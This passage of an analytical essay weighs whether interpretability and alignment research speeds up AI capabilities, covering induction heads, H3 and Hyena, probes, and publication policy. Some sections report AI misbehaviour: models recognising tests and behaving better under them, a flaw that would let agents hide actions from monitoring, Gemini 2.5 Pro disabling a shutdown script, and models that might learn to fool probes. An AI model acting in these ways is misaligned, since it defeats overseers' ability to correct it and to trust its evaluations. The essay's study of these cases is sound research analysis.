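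OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day that Anthropic launched a rival model, which suggests that OpenAI's standard was fairly firm. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI has complained that its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage, since it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and has proposed common ones. A company that loses money by keeping to a standard its rivals may be ignoring could well relax it later. A fix found now may also carry over to more capable models, for which a mistake would do more damage, and that may be what safety researchers were hoping for.

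The worst case is a method that teaches a model to pass tests without changing how it behaves in real use, because this speeds up release without making anyone safer. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*, a Japanese summary of an OpenAI post, reports that more capable models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Monitoring can also fail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaw. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access to its models, and that one evaluator, the interpretability company Goodfire, will examine the models during training.

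### How easily others could supply the fixes

A safety researcher who publishes such a fix speeds up the release very little if the company could easily have found it itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, provides the best evidence on this so far. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared their results. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

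The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods in up to eight hours each. The agents found a better method for all seven failures the people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about \$4 an hour and a human researcher \$150, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost \$960, plus the computing power for training, while one person's eight hours would cost \$1,200.

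The comparison with humans favours the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a second experiment, more relevant to companies, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its roughly 2,400 examples raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning.

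These results suggest that a company with a strong model could often produce its own fix within days for a failure that somebody already knows how to measure. Publishing a human researcher's fix would then do little good or harm. This probably doesn't apply to failures like those of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has very capable models, and it still hadn't released GPT-6.1 Astra about seven weeks after shelving it, although it may have preferred to put the work into later versions. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes every attempted fix slow to test.

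Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a further problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and people and AI systems can overlook the same mistakes in it. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing fix with a serious error that nobody notices. The fix would satisfy the company's release standard, and the company would release an unsafe model sooner than it would have without the fix.

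## Model designs credited to interpretability, and whether to publish

No product like ChatGPT has come out of interpretability, so the case against the field depends on what other people might do with its findings. The argument runs as follows:

1. Understanding how a network works suggests ways to improve it.
2. Far more researchers work on capabilities than on safety, so more of them will try to use any published finding.
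3. Capabilities are easier to advance than safety, so those attempts will succeed more often.
4. Published findings therefore help capabilities more than they help safety.

In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant concluded from this that the field does harm overall. They thought that a typical finding might be good on balance if the two problems were equally hard and equally popular, but that the problems are not. The argument depends on examples of explanations that led to better models, and critics most often cite the induction head.

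### What an induction head does

Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which units called attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head learns its own rule for choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a kind of head that the same Anthropic team had found in small transformers.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the record "came after cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer finds the token with that record, "sat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. The same steps then produce "on the mat". The later head, called the induction head, depends on the earlier one, which is why the team found induction heads in models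 with two layers but not in models with one.

The rule works whatever the tokens are, even in random sequences. Olsson and colleagues suspected that looser versions of the mechanism, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. They followed 34 transformers through training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times to see what changed. They considered their evidence strong for small, simplified models, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones.

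The team was motivated by safety and hoped that reverse-engineering models would help people deal with present safety problems more systematically and anticipate problems in stronger models. Induction heads also formed abruptly during training, and the team thought that studying one sudden change closely might help with others, since a dangerous ability could appear just as suddenly.

### From a recall puzzle to H3

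Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because each head compares every token with every earlier one. The computation grows with $N^2$ for a text of $N$ tokens, so doubling the length quadruples it. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. Developers can train one with computation that grows with $N \log N$, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles it. But in 2022 state space models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting text.

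In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out why by giving small models two puzzles. In one, the model sees "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer 2, the number that followed the first "a". In the other, named after the induction head, it has to recall the token that followed a special marker. They chose these puzzles because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. A two-layer transformer solved the marker puzzle every time, while two existing state space designs got 35.6% and 6.8% right, compared with 5% for guessing.

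Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. In its simplest form, its output is

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned transformations of the input, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and each SSM is a state space model.

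When the layer processes "2" in the puzzle, the shift model supplies the previous token, "a", and multiplying by $V$ in effect stores "2" under the label "a". The diagonal model keeps this in memory through the rest of the sequence. At the last "a", multiplying by $Q$ retrieves only what the layer stored under "a", so the answer is 2. An induction head similarly links each token to the one before it, then searches those links for the current token. H3 got 100% on the marker puzzle and 99.8% on the recall puzzle.

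Three of the H3 researchers then helped develop a successor, Hyena. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced the state space models with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the whole sequence so far, and allowed any number of rounds of convolution and multiplication. H3 is the special case with two rounds. The Hyena team used harder versions of the puzzles, which they described as grounded in recent interpretability work, to identify three properties of attention worth copying: the computation depends on the input, the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text, and any token can influence any later one.

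The table compares the new designs with transformers of about the same size. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. SuperGLUE is a set of language comprehension tasks.

| Model and test | New design | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| H3, 125 million parameters, web text | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers, same test | 19.6 | 20.6 |
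| H3 with two attention layers, 2.7 billion parameters, mixed text | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| The same model, SuperGLUE without examples | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Hyena, 355 million parameters, mixed text | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Hyena, SuperGLUE without examples | 41.5% | 43.8% |
| Hyena, SuperGLUE with three examples | 49.3% | 49.1% |

Hyena's designers mainly wanted more speed, but the speedup was smaller than the formulas suggest. Although $N^2$ is about 630 times $N \log_2 N$ for a text of 8,192 tokens, Hyena was only about twice as fast as the best implementation of attention, because it used the chips less efficiently. At 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast. Poli and colleagues also matched a transformer's quality with nearly a fifth less training computation, but they tested only language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

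### Whether the designs needed interpretability

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, wrote in April 2023 that two recent capabilities papers had cited interpretability work on induction heads as a core motivation, and that their authors had confirmed this. One forum participant quoted the Hyena team as acknowledging that its work "would not have been possible" without research on the inner workings of transformers.

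Acknowledgements tend to be generous, though, and the details of H3 suggest that it owed less to interpretability. The recall puzzle came from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and the multiplications came from earlier work on more efficient forms of attention. The best H3 model's advantage over the transformer also didn't come mainly from the new layer. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to a rival state space design, it reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost as good as H3's 19.6 and better than the transformer's 20.6. Without those attention layers, however, H3 beat the same rival by three points, a large gap.

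The puzzles may have been the more useful contribution. Poli and colleagues found that designs ranked in the same order on their puzzles as on real text, so a designer could reject a bad idea without paying for a full training run. Olsson and colleagues' explanation gave designers a reason to trust such small tests. Someone would probably have tried the puzzles anyway, since the recall puzzle was already six years old, but the explanation may well have saved designers some months.

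Those months matter only if the designs mattered. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 companies were mixing full attention with kinds that need less computation in some of their large models, including Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M1. The lower-compute component it describes as already in industrial use is Gated DeltaNet, not H3 or Hyena. Gated DeltaNet comes from the "fast weights" tradition, as does the 2016 paper that supplied the recall puzzle. Other developers tried such mixtures, found them hard to train and kept to full or sparse attention.

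H3 may have had more influence through the designs that followed it. Tri Dao, one of its two lead designers, went on to develop Mamba with Albert Gu, and Mamba's basic block simplifies H3's. Some later mixed models, such as Hymba, use Mamba. A safety team's finding therefore influenced models that people have trained and released, but indirectly, through several other ideas, and the largest models mostly use different designs.

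### Attention sinks

Another finding may have reached widely used models more directly. A head's attention weights must add up to 100%, even when no token is relevant. In that case, the head often puts most of the weight on the first token of the text or on another token with little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

A better option is to add a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The gate can then be close to 0 when the head has nothing to contribute. Alibaba's Qwen team used such a gate in its Qwen3-Next models in 2025. Tan and colleagues, also at Alibaba, added one to an experimental model and credited it with reducing sinks. The model's accuracy at finding one item in very long texts rose from 56.4% to 60.9%.

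Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts research on attention sinks among the analyses that have led to "numerous fundamental improvements" in AI. He uses "interpretability" broadly, to include informal study of how networks behave. This is fair, but it doesn't establish that anyone needed the finding to invent the gate. The Qwen team was comparing several ways to add gates to attention, and gates have been common in neural networks for decades. Research on sinks helped explain why this gate worked, and may have helped persuade the team to keep it.

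A well-known early study of sinks aimed to let chatbots handle very long conversations without slowing down, so the motive wasn't safety either. If the study sped up AI progress, that was the intended effect of ordinary capabilities research and shouldn't count as spillover from safety work.

### HydraHead

Tan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that interpretability can improve a design, because they tested what happened without it. They wanted to convert a transformer, Qwen3-1.7B, into a more efficient model that keeps full attention in only a quarter of its 448 heads. The rest would use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, losing some details. The team had to choose which heads would keep full attention.

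It used activation patching, a standard interpretability technique. The researchers hid a number in a long text and asked the model for it. They made a second version of the text with a different number, recorded what each head computed on it, and put one head's result into the run on the original text. If $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct number to the other one, the head's importance is

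$$\frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

In a made-up example, the preference is 8 on the original text and −8 on the altered one, a gap of 16. If patching one head lowers the preference from 8 to 6.4, the head's importance is the drop of 1.6 divided by 16, or 0.1. Tan and colleagues called a head critical if its importance was at least 0.01. Only 29 heads qualified, and they were spread over many layers.

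The team then converted the model five times, keeping a different set of heads each time, and tested how often each version found a single hidden item.

| Heads that keep full attention | Texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | Texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed share in each layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random heads within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Random heads from the whole network | 59.4% | 33.0% |
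| The most important heads in each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| The most important heads in the whole network | 98.7% | 81.7% |

Choosing heads by importance across the whole network made a large difference and took little compute, because the ranking settled after about six examples. The team compared this choice only with fixed and random ones. Other researchers have trained models to learn which heads need full attention, or searched automatically for the best arrangement of layers, and either approach might have done as well. The final model had 1.7 billion parameters and scored 3.4 points below the original Qwen3-1.7B on difficult reasoning tests.

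Alibaba's researchers were trying to reduce the computation needed to process long texts, not to improve safety. They drew partly on safety research, including Anthropic's analysis of transformers, and partly on earlier language research, which had found that a network does not need most of its attention heads. Findings can pass from safety researchers to model designers even when no single paper is decisive, so the spillover is hard to attribute and easy to underestimate.

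### Who gains more from a finding

These cases support the claim that understanding a network can suggest improvements. It's less clear that capabilities researchers gain more from them than safety researchers do.

Capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers, and Hobbhahn and Chan observed that most people in machine learning either care directly about better performance or have careers that reward it. But only some of them will use any given finding. H3 and Hyena came from overlapping teams centred on one university, and in spring 2023 a commenter who followed the subject had seen only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory. Researchers with many other sources of ideas may also gain little from one more, which is why Guest and colleagues doubted that accidental contributions matter much overall.

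The claim that capabilities are easier to advance is also true, but it may support the opposite conclusion. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that a problem can be easy because there are many ways to solve it. Another way then adds little, whereas a workable approach to a problem with few solutions may be extremely valuable. Suppose researchers can try $n$ independent routes to a goal, each with probability $p$ of working. One more route of the same kind raises the chance that at least one works by

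$$p(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a capabilities goal has 20 routes that each have a 20% chance of working, and a safety goal has two routes that each have a 5% chance. Adding one more such route to each goal raises the chance of reaching the capabilities goal by about 0.2 percentage points and the chance of reaching the safety goal by 4.5 points. The safety goal gains about 20 times as much, although each safety route is only a quarter as likely to work.

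The invented numbers make this reply look stronger because they represent progress in capabilities as a single goal that researchers either reach or miss. In practice, improvements accumulate, so a team that already has better chips and data still benefits from a kind of attention that needs less computation. The reply is strongest for safety problems that nobody knows how to solve, provided the finding opens a route to solving them.

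Few interpretability findings have clearly helped with safety so far. A critic in a 2023 discussion thought that papers using interpretability for capabilities outnumbered those using it for safety and were better. Others mentioned techniques for steering a model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations, one of which drew on a study of a network trained on the board game Othello. Potts, who is enthusiastic about the field, said in 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it with better post-training and instructions and, as far as the public knows, did not need to look inside the model.

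### Whether any of these advances lasted

In 2023, one defender of interpretability said that, as far as they knew, no design credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. Another challenged critics to name one substantial advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced.

They had a general reason to expect this. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that simple methods that can use more computing power eventually beat designs that rely on human insight. Participants could name some exceptions, such as attention and better ways of telling a model where each token is in the text. Potts uses the second as a counterexample. He says that researchers studied transformers carefully, found problems with the early positional schemes that greater scale would not have solved,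 and developed better schemes that helped make today's very long prompts possible.

The defenders' claim has held up well for H3 and Hyena, but less well for interpretability in Potts's broad sense, because gates and positional schemes are in models that people use. If the field includes only work done for safety, none of these examples clearly made the strongest models arrive sooner.

A clean record is weak evidence, however, if harmful findings are rare but serious. Suppose one interpretability paper in 200 leads to a design that brings dangerous AI forward by two months. Someone who checked 20 random papers would find no harm about 90% of the time, yet the average paper would bring dangerous AI forward by 0.3 days.

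Hobbhahn and Chan concluded from this that a researcher who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't assume that a major one will be harmless too. They also suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to be of much use to anyone. The incentive to use it may also grow. One commenter recalled a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others about how designers have mostly improved networks by tinkering. Tinkering becomes more expensive as training costs rise, so designers may look to interpretability for ideas instead.

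### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case whether to publish, according to how much a finding would advance alignment relative to capabilities. They argued that publishing lets other people build on and correct the work, helps researchers' careers and attracts newcomers. But a published idea can't be taken back, so they advised caution by default and recommended first showing work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people. Less risky work could go to a specialist forum, then a public preprint server, then a conference, with a wider and less safety-minded audience at each step.

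They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest, because these can change how people design and train models. Methods for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, seemed safer to them, and finding another example of a known kind of circuit seemed safer still. One of their hard cases was superposition, in which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A breakthrough there might make models much easier to understand and also cut the cost of running them by a factor of ten.

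In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supported a more general arrangement, in which a network of researchers from different organisations would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He did not think the field was close to dangerous insights, he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth, and he thought it much more urgent to stop people publishing outright capabilities research. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter for safety, it would produce serious capabilities improvements first, and researchers would need to be keeping their findings private by the time it did.

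It is hard to see how a trusted network for sharing findings across organisations would work. When somebody asked how to set one up, a supporter of secrecy replied that he mostly meant keeping findings within a single research group, and had no better answer for independent researchers. Other supporters suggested confidentiality agreements, some of them not legally binding. These might work for a few dozen people who know one another, but every new member makes a leak more likely, and a field that stays small enough to be safe loses much of the benefit of sharing.

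The critic who thought the field harmful overall proposed changing the subject of the research instead. Researchers would study what models value and how to influence those values, and would not try to explain transformers in general. The findings would then be useful mainly for alignment, even if everyone could read them. Others objected that broad research is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for. One participant worried that even narrow research could be unsafe, because studying when models detect that they are being tested could help someone build models that detect it more reliably.

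Neel Nanda, a main contributor to the induction heads paper, opposed secrecy most firmly. He wanted a large and thriving field that included academics with an interest in capabilities, and he thought a rule of doing no harm would be "an unrealistically high standard". He still thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help somebody improve models without teaching them anything about how models work. But he thought the choice of project mattered more, since a result too harmful to publish usually comes from a project the researchers should have skipped. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, because a first project without a mentor was unlikely to affect capabilities at all.

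Nanda had a stake in this argument because it involved his own paper, but he made a good point about how young fields grow. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* added that interpretability produces tools as well as insights, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would rather have capabilities six months further ahead with good tools widely available than a six-month delay without them. Six months is a lot of time to lose, and the trade is worthwhile only if people use the tools to make models safer.

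These policies would have been hard to apply to the induction heads paper. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria, it was a basic insight into transformers, so Anthropic should have circulated it privately at first. Anthropic published it in March 2022, and H3 appeared that December. If the paper had stayed private, H3 might have come somewhat later, with little effect on the strongest models. Interpretability researchers outside Anthropic would still have known the mechanism from an earlier Anthropic paper, but they would not have had the evidence linking it to in-context learning. Publishing was probably the better choice, but nobody could have known in March 2022 that the designs the paper inspired would matter so little.

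## Interpretability as a tool for building and selling models

The design of H3 and Hyena drew on an explanation of a different kind of network. Developers can also use interpretability to find faults in their existing models, train them or monitor them. As with the debugging probe, the spillover is any improvement over the simpler methods the developer would otherwise have used.

### Finding faults in a model and its training

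Engineers were looking inside neural networks to improve them long before many safety researchers took up interpretability. Potts mentions Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a way to trace a network's decisions back to its input and used it to find one of the best image classifiers of the time.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team admire this work but note that the investigators received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions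 amounted to a sophisticated text search. A developer with the same dataset might have found the fault without looking inside the model.

Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release are a better test of what interpretability adds. The company's alignment tests unexpectedly found a misbehaviour rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model, subtracting a pattern from its activations while it ran. The pattern was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, and it roughly represented "this is a test". With the pattern subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

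The usual alternative is to write more realistic tests, but Sonnet 4.5 could recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing them. Nanda and colleagues could think of no other method they expected to beat steering. The 8% is uncertain because the pattern might also have carried ideas related to misbehaviour, causing some of what the team saw. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened but think researchers should check for it. They also note that sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent a great deal of effort, did no better than the pattern from two prompts.

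Developers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its activations. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The team didn't need methods that examine the model's internals, which would have taken a lot of compute on a model of that size. They also used language models to read transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, and found odd outbursts of frustration and signs that the model noticed when it was being tested.

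None of this made a model more capable. A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang came closer to doing so. They trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. They succeeded by finding the directions in the activations that represented the unwanted concept and removing them during training. The method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave much more widely. Any developer with flawed data could use it, whether or not the flaw concerns safety, but it would have to work better than cleaning the data, which is usually the obvious thing to try.

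### Using activations as a reward

DeepSeek's reasoning models learned from answers that a program could check, but many useful tasks have no such answers. One is reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to get a reward for this task from a model's own activations.

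The researchers used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, identified each factual claim in Gemma's answers and checked whether it was true. The researchers then trained two small probes on Gemma's activations, one to find where each claim begins and ends and the other to predict whether Gemini would label it false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, withdraws or corrects it in a separate exchange. Two more probes estimate whether the withdrawal or correction is good. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for readability and relevance.

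A model trained on rewards from probes may learn to evade the probes instead of becoming more accurate, which is a well-known danger. The researchers therefore ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training could change the text the model wrote but not the activations the frozen copy produced for a given text.

| Version of Gemma | Fewer hallucinations than the original |
|---|---|
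| Original model, with probes running and its corrections added to the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model, with no probes running | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections kept apart from the answer | 31% |
| Trained model, with the best of 32 corrections added to the answer | 58% |

Only 10 points of Goodfire's headline 58% reduction in errors come from the model making fewer mistakes unaided. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. Part of the 35 may be due to caution, since the answers then contained about 59 factual claims on average instead of 64. Running the probes with an untrained model achieved more than half of the 58% reduction.

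The simpler method was to ask Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 candidate corrections to choose from, selecting by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by these grades, so the activations contained information that the model's written grades did not. Over the first 300 steps of training, the probes cost about $3,818 to run, while having Gemini check every correction would have cost an estimated $344,064. Because the Gemini figure is only an estimate, the comparison doesn't show whether a model trained directly on Gemini's verdicts would have been more accurate.

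Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, though the researchers checked many of the labels by hand. A test by an outside group with a different judge would be more convincing.

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, withdrawing a doubtful claim improves honesty, while correcting it improves accuracy and therefore capabilities. Goodfire's training pushed the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 withdrawals. The model's general ability hardly changed. Its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and rose from 26.3 to 27.3 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Gemini rated the trained model's answer better than the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs.

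The method could have a much larger effect than it did in the experiment if probes turn out to be the robust reward DeepSeek was hoping for. Nobody yet knows whether they remain reliable during long training. Goodfire trained for only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that with further training the model might learn to fool the probes. They next want to apply the method to sycophancy, but also to shorten code and reasoning without losing performance. Shorter reasoning would make a reasoning model cheaper to run on every task.

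It is less clear whether all this would count as spillover, because better models are partly the aim. Prasad and colleagues hope to use features to "intentionally design models with desirable capabilities". Goodfire describes a longer-term plan to predict what a model will learn from each piece of training data and to intervene when it would learn the wrong thing. In announcing the hallucination results, Goodfire called this a move from "guess-and-check to closed-loop control". If the plan works, it will save developers many failed training runs and speed up progress. Safety research would deserve only part of the credit, because probes became popular through studies of how networks represent grammar and meaning, which according to Barez and colleagues flourished between 2016 and 2019.

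### Watching models in use

A developer can catch dangerous requests or false answers by having a second language model read every conversation, but this costs money each time. A probe adds almost no cost because it reads activations that the first model has to compute anyway.

Goodfire's monitor, which is a probe, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 when it ran on the trained model with corrections going into the answers. For every 100 false claims, it would catch 56, miss 44, and wrongly flag about 10 true claims. Prasad and colleagues found that the trained model properly corrected or withdrew 58% of the false claims the monitor caught. This is useful for a chatbot that answers history questions but far from good enough for one that advises doctors. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the probe when its confidence is high and a more expensive checker otherwise, as other researchers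 already do when monitoring for misuse.

More elaborate tools have mostly not improved on ordinary probes. Nanda's team expected a probe built on a sparse autoencoder's features to work better on unfamiliar inputs because it would be easier to interpret, but it generally didn't. They cite one study in which sparse autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, but the advantage disappeared when the text was only in English. Partly because of these results, the team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders.

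How much a cheap monitor speeds up AI depends on whether the company would have monitored its model anyway. Suppose monitoring with a second language model raises the cost of each answer by 20%, and monitoring with a probe raises it by 1%. A company that would have paid for the second model can now serve about 19% more answers for the same money, but its users are no safer. If the company would otherwise have run no monitor, the probe makes users safer and brings no commercial gain. In practice, a cheap monitor probably has some of both effects.

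### Selling what can be explained

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that interpretability had little or no commercial value when Anthropic began to invest in it. By the time he wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he expected this to change. He announced that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations for decisions. He added that competitors who disliked this prospect should invest more in interpretability themselves. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability start-ups.

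Amodei gives two reasons why a company can't sell AI that nobody understands. Banks and operators of safety-critical systems may refuse it because nobody can put limits on its mistakes, and a few mistakes could do great harm. The law can also prevent its use, as in mortgage lending, where Amodei writes that decisions are legally required to be explainable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a related argument to the American government, that AI may see little use in high-stakes settings if it isn't reliable and secure.

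Suppose a bank wants a language model to assess mortgage applications and has to tell each rejected applicant why. The model can write a reason, but nobody knows whether it is the real one. An interpretability tool might trace the rejection to the part of the model that represents the applicant's debts, and show that changing this part changes the decision. The bank could then give a reason it can defend, and the developer would gain a customer.

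The gain is probably small for now. Researchers can explain only parts of what a model does, and a bank that needs to explain its decisions can have a language model read the documents and a simple scoring formula make the decision. Even a success would have a limited effect on the pace of AI. If explainable models raised total investment by 1% for three years, the formula used earlier for ChatGPT would give a lead of $0.3 \times 0.01 \times 156$ weeks, or about half a week.

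Companies that specialise in interpretability are smaller still. Goodfire has offered developers a service for finding and using features inside open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and in April 2026 its research page listed a project on speeding up the search for new materials. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Goodfire Uses Interpretability to Reduce Hallucinations*, a blog post by MemU, which sells memory software for AI agents. This is a weak source for a funding figure. If correct, the amount raised is 1.5% of the $10 billion that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. Even if investors had put all of it into building stronger models for a year, the same formula would give a lead of an hour or two.

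Reputation may matter more than any of these sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has found that its focus on safety helps it win business from big companies, and interpretability is one of the most visible parts of that focus. But Anthropic's customers also pay for capable models, and nobody has estimated how many would have chosen a competitor if it had not done safety research.

### Interpretability in release decisions

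Amodei hopes that developers will eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan to look for tendencies to deceive or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and other problems. He compares this to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. He expects that such examinations will probably be an important part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. Under release rules like OpenAI's, a good examination can shorten a release delay.

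In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, steering gave Anthropic a reason to be more careful if it would otherwise have believed the 0% result. If Anthropic would instead have distrusted the result and spent months writing better tests, steering brought the release forward by making the existing test work again. Nanda and colleagues describe the case in the second way, as interpretability researchers fixing a broken evaluation. Either way, the audit improved safety because Anthropic learned about behaviour that its tests had missed.

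An examination that falsely reassures a developer would be much worse. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and they consider it unclear whether current methods can catch failures that behavioural tests miss. A model might go on sale sooner because an examination found no problems, even though its worst faults remained. The Sonnet 4.5 example is reassuring because the method made the model look less safe, and a company selling a model has no motive to invent such a result. Outsiders should be more sceptical of results that make a model look safe.

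### More practical research

Nanda's team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team was disappointed by its own progress and others', and most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use software tools. The team now chooses a concrete problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods on that task first. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on this kind of interpretability.

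Interpretability tools that work for safety often work for other purposes too. The clearest example is a project on reasoning models that Nanda's team supervised. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token. The models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model rechecks its work. The base model could recheck its work fairly well when made to write "Wait", but it was bad at choosing when to do so. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, used the reasoning model only to determine when to recheck, and triggered the rechecking by steering. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

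Developers of reasoning models would want to know that the training mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, since this might suggest a cheaper way to train. But the combined system still needed a fully trained reasoning model to determine when to use those skills, so it didn't replace reasoning training.

The new approach also makes some kinds of spillover less likely. Hobbhahn and Chan were most worried about basic insights into how networks work, and a team that drops a line of research after two weeks without signs of progress will probably make fewer of them. One commenter on the post saw this as the approach's main fault, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. If the commenter is right, the field is giving up some of its largest possible benefits along with some of its largest possible harms. It still produces a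 steady supply of modest tools, whose side effects are easier to foresee. Testing against simple baselines also helps researchers foresee them, because a tool that can't beat prompting or a plain probe won't speed up anyone's work.

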